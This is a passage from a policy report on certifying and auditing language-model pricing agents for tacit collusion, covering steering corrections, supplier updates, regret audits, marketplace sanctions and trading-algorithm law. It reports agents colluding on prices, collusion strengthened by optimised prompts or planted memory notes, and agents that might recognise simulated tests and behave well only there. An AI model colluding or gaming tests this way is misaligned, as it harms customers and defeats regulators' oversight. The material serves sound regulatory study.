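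Riemer and colleagues would instead tie each certificate to a fixed prompt template. The certificate would lapse if the firm added instructions, fine-tuned the model (trained it further) or altered its activations. They compare this to product safety certificates, which typically lapse when someone modifies the product after sale.

Added instructions can make an agent's behaviour much worse. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers refined an extra instruction for pricing agents over several rounds. Agents given the instruction colluded more stably than agents without it, including in market configurations that the researchers had not used to refine it.

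A template needs blanks, because the agent receives new costs, prices and sales every day. If a blank accepted free text, a manager could write "avoid a price war" in it without changing the template. The certificate should therefore restrict the blanks to numbers and entries from a fixed list.

Riemer and colleagues' examples of what voids a certificate do not include new tools, memory or data feeds. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes a different kind of certificate, which limits how independently an agent may act. It has a broader scope, covering the model, prompts, tools and operating environment, and a change to any of these can invalidate it.

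A pricing agent's certificate should also cover the tools it can use. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that an agent approved to read a calendar may later gain access to email without any change to its code. A pricing agent with email could write to competitors, and a test in which only prices pass between sellers cannot show whether it would. The certificate should also specify the form and frequency of the agent's data, since both differed between the arrangements that led to high prices and those that led to low prices in the experiments by Bichler and colleagues.

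### A narrow or a broad certificate

Riemer and colleagues describe a choice between narrow certificates, which might cover a single product, prompt, price range and region, and broad ones, which cover a model across many uses.

Narrow certificates are expensive for firms with many products. A retailer that sells 20 kinds of product in three regions would need 60 certificates. The earlier estimate for a test in 20 markets was $9,700, so the model calls alone would cost $582,000. A model's developer could pay for a broad certificate once, and all its customers could rely on it.

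A narrow certificate is more reliable, because the examiner can closely match the simulated markets to the real one. A broad certificate assumes that the agent will behave similarly in untested markets and with untested prompts. Garra's results show how risky this assumption is for prompts.

Firms could get around both broad and narrow certificates. With a broad one, a firm could search for a prompt that makes the approved model collude. With a narrow one, it could submit the product line where its agent competes best and quietly use the agent for the others too. A regulator would then have to find out which agent had priced which product.

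A reasonable compromise is to certify one fixed agent for a stated range of markets. The examiner would draw scenarios from the whole range, including its extremes, and a firm that wanted a wider range would pay for more scenarios.

### Correcting an agent that fails

A firm whose agent fails can correct it and submit it for a new test. Riemer and colleagues say the correction should restore competition and meet three other requirements. It should work in conditions beyond those used to develop it, while relying on a small amount of data that others can audit. It should leave the agent's economic competence intact. It should also be hard for the firm to reverse secretly after certification.

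The examiner can use new scenarios to check whether the correction works more widely. A market with a single seller is a simple test of competence, because the most profitable price there is the monopoly price. Fish and colleagues used such a market to choose a model for their experiments. Garra did the same and found that DeepSeek-V3 failed, while DeepSeek-V3.1 was usable. If a corrected agent charges far too little when it has no competitors, its owner has a good reason to remove the correction.

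Riemer and colleagues propose a steering vector, which they built from 100 examples of the agent's reasoning. A regulator or other outsider could build and audit one without access to the developer's training process.

### Whether steering works elsewhere

Riemer and colleagues' steering vector had less effect on the prices of more expensive products. With both agents steered, the correlation between steering strength and price was 0.89 for the product that cost $3.20 to make and 0.46 for the one that cost $10. The correlation with profit gain was 0.97 for the first product and 0.86 for the second.

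These correlations show that steering moved profits in the intended direction, but not that prices reached the competitive level. The paper gives no average prices for the more expensive products, so its results would not justify a certificate for them.

The researchers used the same reasoning examples to build vectors for five of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The table shows the results with the strongest steering towards competition. The last column shows whether the results meet the earlier limits, which require the whole confidence interval to lie within 5 cents of $1.473 for price and below 0.10 for profit gain.

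| Steered model | Average price | Profit gain | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 7 billion parameters | $1.494 ± 0.013 | 0.013 ± 0.042 | Yes |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | $1.575 ± 0.110 | 0.010 ± 0.024 | No, price may be too high |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | $1.480 ± 0.009 | −0.007 ± 0.045 | Yes |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | $1.508 ± 0.015 | 0.062 ± 0.050 | No, profit gain may be too high |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | $1.569 ± 0.045 | −0.001 ± 0.053 | No, price too high |
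| Qwen3, 32 billion | $1.486 ± 0.010 | 0.025 ± 0.036 | Yes |

Riemer and colleagues say that the method carries over almost flawlessly to large models and loses some performance only when a model is too small to price well. The 14-billion-parameter model does not fit this account, because its price was much further above the competitive level than the 4-billion-parameter model's.

Its profit gain was still practically zero. Two sellers who both kept prices at $1.57 would have a profit gain of about 0.34, so this model's prices must have varied a lot. Steering may have made the model worse at pricing, or the model may have priced erratically from the start. The paper does not report the model's unsteered prices, which would help settle this.

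Research on other behaviours also suggests that steering can be unreliable. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites a finding by Tan and colleagues that a steering vector which works on some inputs can fail or have the opposite effect on others. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that the effect can also vary with the prompt template. A steered agent therefore needs a separate test for each model and template.

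Certifiers may be able to reject some steering vectors before doing any market runs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering works more reliably when the differences between the contrasting examples point in similar directions. Calculating this similarity takes little compute.

### Keeping the correction in place

Steering is easy to remove because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. If a firm stops adding the vector, its agent goes back to overcharging. The firm can also reverse the vector's sign, which makes the agent collude more strongly than in any of Riemer and colleagues' other experiments.

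Prompting and retraining have different weaknesses:

| Correction | What it requires | Evidence from pricing experiments | How a firm could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction not to collude | Control of the prompt | Worked for GPT-5.4 but raised the DeepSeek agents' prices | Delete the instruction |
| Steering vector | Access to activations and about 100 examples | Met both limits in three of the six models above | Stop adding the vector or reverse its sign |
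| Retraining | More data and computing power | Reduced collusion in the experiment by Chen and colleagues | Retrain the model or go back to the original |

Riemer and colleagues expect retraining to last longer than steering, but warn that it may also change unrelated abilities. Even retraining offers little protection if the firm runs an open model itself, since the firm can download the original again.

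Who runs the model therefore matters more than which correction it uses. If an outside host runs the corrected model and sends the retailer only prices, the retailer cannot remove the correction on its own. The certifier would still have to check that the host leaves the correction in place.

### Suppliers that change the model

A firm's agent can change even if the firm changes nothing itself. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that suppliers of hosted models update the weights, safety policies and infrastructure without changing the address customers use to reach the model. *Silent Updates* (2026) notes that a compliance document may then describe a system that is no longer in use.

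*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) repeatedly asked language models how much to invest in the same start-up, changing only the founder's name and university. Of four models audited in September 2025, only a date-stamped version of GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way a year later. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but by about a fifth less, and its overall pattern of bias had changed significantly. Its preference for those founders hardly changed over the next five weeks, which suggests the year's change was more than ordinary variation.

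The result concerns prices rather than investment decisions, but it shows that naming a dated version in a certificate may not be enough. Annual renewal would not solve the problem either, because Facchini found that suppliers promise at most six months' notice before withdrawing a model, and some promise none. In the two cases where Facchini could compare the promise with what happened, the supplier had promised six months and gave three.

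A certifier therefore needs a way to detect changes between renewals. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that requests a single token from a model and checks whether the probabilities the model assigns to possible tokens have shifted. This can detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. It works only if the supplier discloses the probabilities, and it cannot show whether the agent's prices have changed.

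To find that out, the examiner has to test the agent again. *RADE* (2026), a framework for operating language-model systems safely, recommends testing every update on a fixed set of old cases and a set of new ones. It also suggests measuring how often the old and new versions produce different outcomes. For a pricing agent, the examiner could reuse saved price histories and record whether each new price falls below, inside or above the permitted band.

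Even an unchanged agent will sometimes give different answers to the same question. If it prices inside the band 90 per cent of the time and above the band 10 per cent of the time, two of its answers will fall in different categories 18 per cent of the time. Only a disagreement rate clearly above 18 per cent would be evidence that the agent has changed.

Aviation has a useful rule for deciding which changes need a full test. Under DO-330, a standard for software tools used to develop aircraft systems, a tool needs new approval after a change that affects how its output relates to the aims of certification, and the applicant has to prove that a change has no such effect (*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, 2026). Under a similar rule for pricing agents, a short test might be enough after a supplier replaced its servers, but a firm that reworded its prompt would need a full test, because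 even small changes in wording can shift prices a lot.

### Memory, learning and new rivals

Many agents keep notes from one decision to the next. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes a digital certificate that becomes invalid when an agent's tools change but not when its memories do. That is too lenient for pricing. Fish and colleagues raised prices by almost 4 cents, most of the 5 cents that the band allows, by planting notes about price wars.

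A certifier cannot approve every note in advance, but it can limit the length of notes and how long the agent keeps them. It can also start some test runs with notes that favour high prices, to see whether the agent returns to competitive prices.

Agents that keep training while in use are harder to certify. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) trained language-model agents further by rewarding them for the results of their pricing, some against a rival that copied their last price and others against one that cheated. When paired with copies of themselves, both kinds earned the same profits, but only those trained against the cheater learned to punish undercutting enough to sustain those profits, and only in four of nine training runs. Testing the agents before this training could not have shown which behaviour they would learn. The firm should therefore train a separate copy and have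 that copy tested before using it to set prices.

The firm cannot control which competitors it will face. In Garra's experiments, adding an active third seller that priced at random lowered prices more than a warning in the prompt or a charge for expected damages did. A new competitor may also raise prices, as some combinations of models did in Lee's experiment.

It would be unfair to cancel a firm's certificate because a competitor had switched models, and the firm may not know about the switch. The certifier is better placed to find out, because competitors have to submit their agents too. The certifier could test existing agents against each new one and suspend a firm's certificate only if that firm's agent overcharged in the test.

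### A specimen certificate

The certificate below is for Shop A, the online bookshop from the first example. Its results are invented, but it uses the limits from the compromise test described earlier, plus the price band. A file's fingerprint is a short code calculated from its contents, so the code changes if anyone alters the file.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Holder and status | Shop A; active |
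| Permitted use | One price decision a day for each printed book on the shop's own website |
| Range | United States; books that cost the shop $2 to $20; two to four competing sellers |
| Model | Open model with 32 billion parameters, identified by the fingerprint of its files |
| Correction | Steering towards competition at strength 50, applied by an outside host |
| Prompt | Template 4; blanks accept only numbers and catalogue codes |
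| Data | Costs, sales and all sellers' prices for the past 100 days |
| Memory | Up to 200 words of notes, cleared after 300 decisions |
| Tools | None; no access to email or the web |
| Test | 20 unpublished markets with 27 runs each; rivals included copies, colluders and competitors |
| Profit gain | Average 0.04 (limit 0.10); highest upper bound in any market 0.21 (limit 0.30) |
| Price | On average 1 per cent above the competitive level (limit 3.4 per cent) |
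| Valid | 1 November 2026 to 31 October 2027, subject to the conditions below |

| Change | Consequence |
|---|---|
| New costs, prices or sales within the tested range | None |
| New prompt wording, tool, data source or memory limit | Certificate lapses until the agent passes a full test |
| New model version, further training or any change to the steering | Certificate lapses until the agent passes a full test |
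| Host changes its equipment or software but not the model files | Host reports the change; agent takes a short test on old and new scenarios |
| Unexplained change in the model's output | Certificate suspended until the agent passes a short test |
| Products, regions or numbers of sellers outside the range | No permission until the agent passes additional scenarios |
| New competitor, or several competitors adopting the same model | Certifier runs additional tests; certificate stays active unless the agent fails |

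The condition on prompt wording could cost the shop the most. A full test takes $9,700 in model calls, so rewording the prompt every month would cost about $116,000 a year. The shop would do better to save up its changes and submit them together.

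## Checking agents after deployment

Passing a test in simulated markets doesn't establish what an agent will charge in a real one, so some researchers would rather examine prices and sales from the real market. The most developed method is the regret audit, which Hartline and colleagues proposed in 2024. It tests whether a seller could have earned more by pricing differently, and a regulator can run it without knowing the demand formula, the seller's exact costs or the contents of its software. Other researchers would act on the market as a whole, by fining agents that keep prices high or having marketplaces exclude them.

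### What regret measures

Regret is the extra profit per period that a seller would have made by charging different prices while its rivals' prices stayed the same. It is zero at the competitive price. If both sellers in the standard two-seller market charge the monopoly price of $1.925, each earns $33.75 a period but could earn about $41 by undercutting the other, so each has a regret of about $7.

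The audit uses a stricter version called calibrated regret. The auditor groups the seller's decisions by price and asks, for each price, whether a different one would have earned more on those occasions. For a seller whose product costs c to make, calibrated regret over T rounds is

R(c) = max over σ of (1/T) × Σ_t [ (σ(p_t) − c) × x_t(σ(p_t)) − (p_t − c) × x_t(p_t) ]

Here p_t is the price in round t, and x_t(p) is the quantity the seller would have sold in that round at price p. The symbol σ stands for a replacement rule, such as "whenever you charged $1.90, charge $1.70 instead", and the most profitable rule gives the maximum.

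A seller can use published learning programs to bring its regret close to zero whatever its rivals do. The audit could therefore be the basis for a workable court order, which Breyer thought impossible. The court would order each firm to keep its regret low, and each firm could comply on its own.

This standard is broader than Harrington's definition of collusion. The patient agent that led its rival by holding its price at about $1.63 punished nobody. But its most profitable reply to the rival's $1.54 is about $1.50, so it would have regret and could fail. Hartline and colleagues accept this result, because they regard it as collusion when a seller gives up profit now because of how its rivals will respond later.

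### The steps of an audit

The audit has four steps:

1. In every round, the seller's software logs the probability it gave to each possible price, the price it then drew at random, and the quantity it sold.
2. The auditor estimates what the seller would have sold at other prices. If the software gave a price a 5 per cent chance and drew it, the auditor counts those sales 20 times, to stand in for similar rounds in which the software drew something else.
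3. The auditor calculates regret for every cost in a plausible range and keeps the lowest figure.
4. The auditor adds a margin for error and compares the total with a threshold.

The search over costs is necessary because the same price can be competitive for one seller and collusive for another. A shop that charges $20 for a book may be overcharging if it paid $5, but not if it paid $15. The regulator seldom knows the seller's true cost, so the seller fails only if no plausible cost would make its prices close to the most profitable ones.

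This can excuse even monopoly pricing. If the regulator in the standard market thought a unit might cost $1.53 instead of $1, two sellers who both charged the monopoly price would appear to have no regret.

### Two sellers and an unknown cost

Hartline and colleagues illustrate their audit with a simpler market. Seller 1's product costs 0.1 to make and seller 2's costs 0.2. Each customer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1. The customer buys the product whose value exceeds its price by more, or neither if both are priced above their value. The prices below are from the paper, and the other figures follow from this demand.

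| | Competitive prices | Collusive prices |
|---|---|---|
| Seller 1's price | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Seller 2's price | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Seller 1's profit per customer | 0.159 | 0.171 |
| Seller 2's profit per customer | 0.114 | 0.120 |
| Seller 1's most profitable reply | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Seller 1's regret | 0 | 0.006 |

When seller 2 charges 0.66, the share of customers who buy from seller 1 is 0.942 − p₁, provided that seller 1 charges no more than its rival. Its profit per customer is then

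(p₁ − c) × (0.942 − p₁)

which is highest when p₁ = (0.942 + c) ÷ 2. At the true cost of 0.1, the best price is 0.52, so seller 1 is charging too much at 0.60. But 0.60 would be exactly right if the cost were

c = 2 × 0.60 − 0.942 = 0.258

A regulator that considers costs of up to 0.26 plausible would find no regret for seller 1, which would therefore look competitive. Seller 2 would need a cost of about 0.38 to look equally competitive.

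Even a smaller error about costs hides most of the regret. In this example, regret equals the square of the gap between the actual price and the best one. If the regulator's range ends at 0.2, the gap shrinks from about 0.08 to 0.03, and regret falls from 0.006 to 0.0008. Even without the error, regret was less than 4 per cent of seller 1's profit, although its customers were paying 20 per cent too much. The audit measures the profit a seller passes up, which can be far smaller than the harm to customers.

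The same market shows why the auditor groups decisions by price. Suppose seller 1 can recognise customers who value both products at less than 0.5. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. It earns 0.178 per customer, slightly more than the 0.177 it could earn from the best single price. An auditor who compared seller 1's earnings only with those from single prices would find no regret. But seller 1 would have earned more from the customers it charged 0.66 if it had charged them 0.60, and calibrated regret includes that missed gain.

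### How much data an audit needs

The audit can estimate sales at a price only if the seller sometimes charges it. The original version therefore requires that every possible price have some chance of being chosen in every round. A seller can comply by adding a simple program that occasionally overrides the pricing agent with a random price. This costs the seller a little profit, and some customers will see odd prices.

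The following number of rounds is enough to guarantee a reliable result:

T = 2 × ln(2k² ÷ α) × (k × p_max ÷ r)² × (1 ÷ π_min + 1)²

Here k is the number of possible prices, p_max is the highest of them, and π_min is the smallest probability the seller ever gives any price. The regulator chooses the error rate α and the target regret r. A seller whose regret is at most r then passes with probability at least 1 − α, and a seller whose regret is at least 2r, even at the most favourable plausible cost, fails with probability at least 1 − α.

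To catch the collusion in the example, r would have to be about 0.003. With 19 possible prices, 1 per cent of rounds set at random and an error rate of 5 per cent, the formula gives about 2.5 quadrillion rounds. A much easier case, with five prices that each have at least a 10 per cent chance and a target of 0.01, still needs about 420 million rounds. That target is also too lenient to catch the two sellers.

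These are worst-case guarantees, so a real audit might need less data, but nobody has shown how much less. A shop that sets one price a day produces only 365 rounds a year. The method also assumes that the seller's cost stays the same throughout, which would be wrong for petrol.

Language models add a practical difficulty because an agent normally returns a single price, not a list of probabilities. The firm could estimate the probabilities by giving the agent the same data many times and counting how often it gives each answer, but this would require many more calls to the model.

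### Prices that a seller never charges

Some sellers, such as a shop that charges $2.99 but never $3.00, have good reasons to avoid certain prices. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, changed the audit so that these sellers can pass. For each price the seller never charges, the auditor assumes the highest sales that the data allow. Customers do not buy more when a price rises, so sales at $3.00 cannot exceed sales at $2.99, and the shop can have missed out on at most a cent per sale. The researchers call the result pessimistic regret.

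The refinement helps much less when a seller never tries low prices. If the data include no lower price for comparison, the auditor assumes every customer would have bought. Suppose seller 1 in the example always charged the competitive price of 0.50. The auditor would assume the seller could have sold to everyone at 0.45 and earned 0.35 per customer instead of 0.16. As in certification, the burden of proof is on the seller, so an honest seller would fail badly until it had tried some lower prices.

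The researchers also tested what happens when the regulator knows little about costs. In each of 100 runs, two Q-learning programs competed in the same market for a million rounds, with prices in steps of 0.05. The programs mostly settled at 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. Seller 1's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only about 0.003 if the regulator assumed a cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, a regulator that knew the true cost would flag the seller, but one that thought 0.3 was plausible would not.

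Both programs used the correct figure for their costs but still arrived at prices that would have suited a seller with higher costs. Hartline and colleagues conclude that the regulator should investigate what costs are reasonable in the market before relying on the audit.

Their simulation tests the estimate of regret but leaves out the margin for error. That margin would be about 150 under the published formula, after a million rounds and at 95 per cent confidence, in a market where no seller can earn more than 1 per customer. Every seller in the simulation, including a perfectly competitive one, would fail the audit if the margin were included. The audit therefore sets a well-defined standard, but regulators cannot yet apply it to most sellers.

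One way to reduce the data needed is to prevent regret instead of measuring it later. Hartline, Wang and Zhang describe a proposal by the economists Sylvain Chassang and Juan Ortner to have each firm attach a monitoring program to its pricing software. The pricing software and the monitoring program together would have to satisfy a no-regret condition.

### Whether high prices leave evidence

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* rejects relying on later enforcement because tacit collusion leaves no "observable violations". It argues that high prices alone are not enough evidence of collusion, because many markets have high prices for other reasons, and that regulators would either fail to act or punish innocent firms.

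The regret audit is a good answer in principle. If the law defined the violation as persistently high regret, the evidence would be the seller's own prices and sales, so nobody would have to find a message, an instruction or a revealing passage in a reasoning trace. The audit also separates collusion from market power. A power station whose customers have no alternative can charge a high price without regret, because a lower price would earn it less. Two sellers do have regret if each keeps its price above the one that would earn it the most, given the other's price.

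In practice, many sellers' violations are still unobservable. The audit works only if the regulator knows costs fairly well, the seller keeps honest records and there is a huge amount of data. It is most promising for large online markets with millions of pricing decisions a day.

The audit can also penalise sellers that do no harm. An agent that prices badly has regret whether or not it colludes. Hartline and colleagues think this acceptable because programs that price well are easy to obtain. But an agent that charges too little also has regret, even though its customers benefit. A regulator could avoid punishing such agents by considering only replacement rules that lower the price.

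### Fining agents while they trade

A regulator could also make collusion less profitable. Riemer and colleagues tested this by adding a "Warden", a copy of the DeepSeek model that set the firms' prices. The Warden received the firms' past prices and profits and could fine each firm. The researchers instructed it to keep prices low in the long run while fining as little as possible.

| Instruction to the sellers | Sellers | Average price: no Warden | Average price: Warden | Profit gain: no Warden | Profit gain: Warden | Fines as share of profit |
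|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 2 | $1.669 | $1.641 | 0.442 | 0.393 | 4.2% |
| Maximise profit | 3 | $1.551 | $1.629 | 0.154 | 0.308 | 2.8% |
| Hint to cooperate | 2 | $1.660 | $1.691 | 0.323 | 0.465 | 4.8% |
| Hint to cooperate | 3 | $1.684 | $1.611 | 0.418 | 0.281 | 5.4% |
| Collude | 2 | $1.782 | $1.736 | 0.611 | 0.559 | 4.1% |
| Collude | 3 | $1.832 | $1.864 | 0.642 | 0.748 | 2.8% |

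With the Warden, prices and profit gain fell in three of the six set-ups and rose in the other three. The confidence intervals with and without it overlap in all six, so the experiment gives no good evidence that the Warden helped or did harm.

The fines were probably too small to deter collusion. With two sellers told to maximise profit, the fines took about a quarter of the extra profit from high prices, so colluding was still profitable. The Warden was told that fines should hardly affect the firms' profitability, which ruled out a serious deterrent. It was also given no rule for deciding when to fine, so a seller could not have worked out which prices would avoid one.

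*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a study by Chica and colleagues in which Q-learning programs set prices for competing platforms and paid a penalty whenever their price was above the market average. Collusion fell sharply as the penalty grew, and almost disappeared at the highest penalties. The programs learned from their rewards over many rounds, so the result may not carry over to a language model that only reads about its fines.

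### Published rules with automatic sanctions

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave agents a much more structured set of penalties. Their agents decided how much of several goods to produce, as in the earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues where firms divided the market between them. Each market had two firms, which used the same model in three of the six pairings and different models in the other three.

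The researchers wrote the rules in a public file they call a governance graph. It lists the states a firm can be in, what moves it from one state to another, the sanctions that follow, and how it can return to good standing. For example, a firm might move from good standing to a warning, then to a fine, and back to good standing after a period of compliance.

Two programs enforce the rules. The Oracle examines public market results and opens a case when it finds evidence of coordination. The Controller then applies one of the sanctions that the file provides for and records it in a log that nobody can rewrite. Neither program changes the quantities that the agents choose, so the agents have to respond to the sanctions themselves.

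The researchers ran 90 markets under each of three conditions: no rules, a written ban on collusion in the prompt, and the governance graph. They sorted the results into tiers by how far the firms had specialised in different goods and how concentrated production had become. Without rules, the average tier was 3.1 and half the runs showed severe collusion. The written ban made no reliable difference, but the governance graph lowered the average tier to 1.8 and severe collusion to five runs in 90.

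This is a large effect, and much stronger evidence for market-level enforcement than the Warden provides. Its cause is less clear, because the graph combined public rules, sanctions and a way back to compliance. The two experiments also used different models and different kinds of market. The tiers measure how firms divided the goods, so a low tier does not show that customers paid competitive prices. Riemer and colleagues note that profits stayed above the competitive level in both experiments.

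The agents may also have learned to avoid whatever the Oracle checks for. If it checks for specialised production, firms could stop specialising and restrict output in a less obvious way. A regulator should therefore judge such a system partly by a measure that the enforcement programs do not use.

### What marketplaces can do

Outside a laboratory, someone has to run the Oracle and the Controller. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes shared environments with agreed rules from the open internet, where no central authority governs the agents. Each firm in a shared environment controls only its own agent and cannot alone prevent some of the failures that arise between agents. An online marketplace is a shared environment whose operator can set rules for every seller.

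The operator also has better information than an outside regulator. It records each seller's prices and sales. If it supplies the pricing software, it may also know their costs, because sellers have to enter them. Hartline and colleagues suggest that platforms such as Airbnb and eBay could log these costs and require prices that are competitive given those costs. This would close much of the gap that the two-seller example shows, although sellers might then report inflated costs.

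Idowu and colleagues describe sanctions that a platform could apply in stages. It could give each agent a trust score and send fewer high-value transactions to those with low scores. It could also confine an agent to a restricted part of the market, suspend it for a time, or ban it permanently. For monitoring, they point to electricity markets and public procurement, where authorities routinely scan prices and bids for suspicious patterns and investigate any that stand out. A marketplace could use a similar, simple scan to choose which sellers to audit.

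Exclusion works only if the agent cannot return under another name. A developer can change a model slightly and present it as new, and there is no agreed rule for how much change makes a different agent. Marketplaces could reduce this problem by sanctioning the firm instead of the agent. Idowu and colleagues also warn that severe sanctions may discourage legitimate cooperation, and that it can be hard to tell which agent caused a collusive result.

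The operator may have little reason to act. In the standard two-seller market, customers spend about $139 a period at competitive prices and $140 at monopoly prices, when they buy fewer units but pay more for each. A marketplace that charges a percentage of sales would earn slightly more if its sellers colluded. One that charges a fixed fee per item would lose 23 per cent of its income, so it would have much more reason to want low prices. No marketplace can police sellers that trade only through their own websites.

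### Before or after

A test estimates how an agent tends to behave, whereas an audit examines what one seller did over a certain period. Hartline and colleagues illustrate the difference with a seller who flips a coin to choose between a collusive program and a competitive one. If the coin selects the competitive program, the seller passes the audit, even if the auditor knows about the coin. A certifier who tested the same arrangement many times would see collusion in about half the runs.

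| | Test before deployment | Regret audit | Sanctions by a marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Can detect** | High prices in simulated markets, and retaliation against forced price cuts | Profitable price changes that a seller passed up in the real market | Suspicious patterns across all sellers on the site |
| **Can miss** | Agents that behave differently in real markets | Collusion that higher costs would explain | Patterns that nobody thought to look for, and sales elsewhere |
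| **Harm stops** | Before customers pay, if the agent fails | After enough data have accumulated | Possibly within a few rounds |
| **Main costs** | Test fees and delays for every firm, including competitive ones | Record-keeping and random prices for sellers; overcharges for customers in the meantime | Monitoring for the operator; wrongful sanctions for some sellers |

The timing of checks matters most to customers. In experiments by Riemer and colleagues, two agents told to maximise profit charged about 20 cents too much on 87 units a period. If each period were a day, customers would overpay by about $6,200 in a year, not counting the loss to those who stopped buying. The compromise certification test would cost more, at $9,700 in model calls. For two small shops, checking afterwards could therefore be cheaper than testing first, even if the overcharge lasted all year. For a retailer that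 sells thousands of units a day, the same overcharge per unit would exceed the cost of the test within weeks.

An audit has a clear advantage over any simulation because it examines the prices that customers paid, so an agent cannot pass by recognising a test and behaving well only there. The main weaknesses of audits are missing records and unknown costs. A certifier could help to fix both by requiring, as a condition of the certificate, that the agent log its price probabilities and the firm record its costs.

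The certifier could then compare an agent's regret in testing with its regret after deployment. It can calculate regret exactly in a simulated market, where it knows the demand formula, and estimate regret after deployment from the agent's records. If an agent had almost no regret in testing but a lot after deployment, the certifier would have reason to suspend the certificate and find out whether the simulated markets were unrealistic or the agent had recognised them as simulations.

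## Who would certify, and with what legal force

An examiner needs no permission to run simulated markets, but only a law or a marketplace's rules can make a firm submit its agent and accept the result. The nearest existing requirement covers trading algorithms, which are programs that decide the price, timing or quantity of orders for shares and other financial products. Regulators in Europe and India want these programs tested before firms use them, but the tests are meant to prevent disorderly trading rather than collusion.

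### How trading algorithms are tested

In the EU, separate regulations cover trading venues, such as stock exchanges, and the firms that trade on them. The regulation for venues, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), requires them to make their members test each algorithm before its first use and after any substantial update. Members must use the venue's own facilities for the conformance test, which checks basic functions, such as whether the algorithm can place, change and cancel orders correctly.

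Members of a trading venue must test whether their algorithms could contribute to disorderly trading, for example by flooding the market with mistaken orders. Each member certifies to the venue that it has done the test and explains how. The venue must offer a realistic simulation or dummy securities to trade, but members can test elsewhere. The European Commission did not oblige venues to check whether a member's test was adequate or what it found. In practice, members therefore certify themselves, although a venue can suspend or expel those that break its conditions.

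The second regulation, 2017/589, sets out the firm's own duties. The United Kingdom kept it after leaving the EU. The British text, *General organisational requirements*, requires a firm to test for disorderly trading in an environment separate from the live market. The firm must establish that the algorithm behaves as intended and keeps working in stressed markets. A person chosen by senior management then authorises its use. The firm may use a supplier's test environment, but it stays fully responsible for the testing. It must also review its algorithms every year and record who made and approved each material change.

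India gives exchanges a larger role. SEBI's *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), a circular from the country's securities regulator, allows brokers to offer algorithmic trading to the public only after an exchange has approved each algorithm. Brokers need fresh approval for any change. The exchange is responsible for simulation tests and can stop a single algorithm's orders with a kill switch. Every order carries an identifier so investigators can trace it.

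SEBI calls an algorithm a "black box" if users cannot see its logic. The provider of a black box must also register it as a new algorithm if that logic changes. A language model that sets prices would be a black box by this definition.

SEBI first set a start date of August 2025 for the Indian rules, but the full framework applied to all brokers only from April 2026, according to Business Standard. In the meantime, SEBI set deadlines for registering algorithms and joining a trial session, and barred brokers that missed them from taking on new retail clients for this kind of trading.

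| | EU and UK trading firms | Retail trading in India | Proposed certificate for pricing agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who tests** | The firm, sometimes through its supplier | The exchange | An independent examiner |
| **Who approves** | A person chosen by the firm's management | The exchange | The certifier |
| **Main concern** | Faults and disorderly trading | Investor safety and market integrity | Prices above the competitive level |
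| **After a substantial change** | New test | New approval or registration | New test and certificate |

A test for disorder would not reveal tacit collusion, because colluding algorithms can trade in an orderly way. Suppose two dealers' algorithms both offer to buy a share at $9.90 and sell it at $10.10, when competition would narrow the prices to $9.98 and $10.02. Someone who buys 1,000 shares and then sells them pays the dealers $200 instead of $40. Yet both algorithms place valid orders, stay within the venue's price limits and behave the same way every day. A price war between them would look more like disorder, even though it would help customers.

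The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) gives some idea of how well firms test themselves. The FCA, one of Britain's financial regulators, examined ten trading firms. All had adequate automatic limits on their orders, and most did the required conformance tests. Simulation tests varied much more. Some firms put a lot of expertise into them, while others ran unsophisticated ones or seemed to consider only a narrow range of market conditions. Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the supplier's simulations, and some did not understand well how those algorithms had been developed.

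Some firms also tested mainly whether an algorithm worked, and considered misconduct more thoroughly only when they reviewed completed trades. A retailer that tested its pricing agent this way might learn that the agent never crashed but miss that it colluded. The review covers only ten firms and does not estimate how much harm their tests prevented. Still, it suggests that a legal duty to test does not necessarily produce good tests, even after the rules have been in force for more than seven years.

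National authorities in the EU had also diverged in how they supervised testing, outsourcing and other controls, so the EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA (2026), issued non-binding guidance. *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a summary by the law firm CMS, notes that the underlying rules do not specifically address AI. ESMA has also proposed revised rules for venues, which would keep the duty to test against disorderly trading.

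### What competition law requires

Competition authorities have so far focused on firms that share pricing software or confidential data. *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* (Jain and Kiran, 2025) describes two American examples. In March 2024, the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice told a court in a price-fixing case that hotels cannot use algorithms to evade competition law. The Department of Justice also alleged that RealPage, a software company, had enabled landlords to share sensitive data and align their rents. As the landlords' shared supplier, RealPage was a link between competitors that a court could examine.

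California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, applies to pricing methods that two or more firms use and that draw on competitors' data. It bars firms from using such a method as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and from coercing another firm into adopting the method's recommended price. The law also makes it easier to start a case, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. Two bookshops that used the same language model and gave it each other's prices might well be using such a method, but they would not break the law without a conspiracy or coercion.

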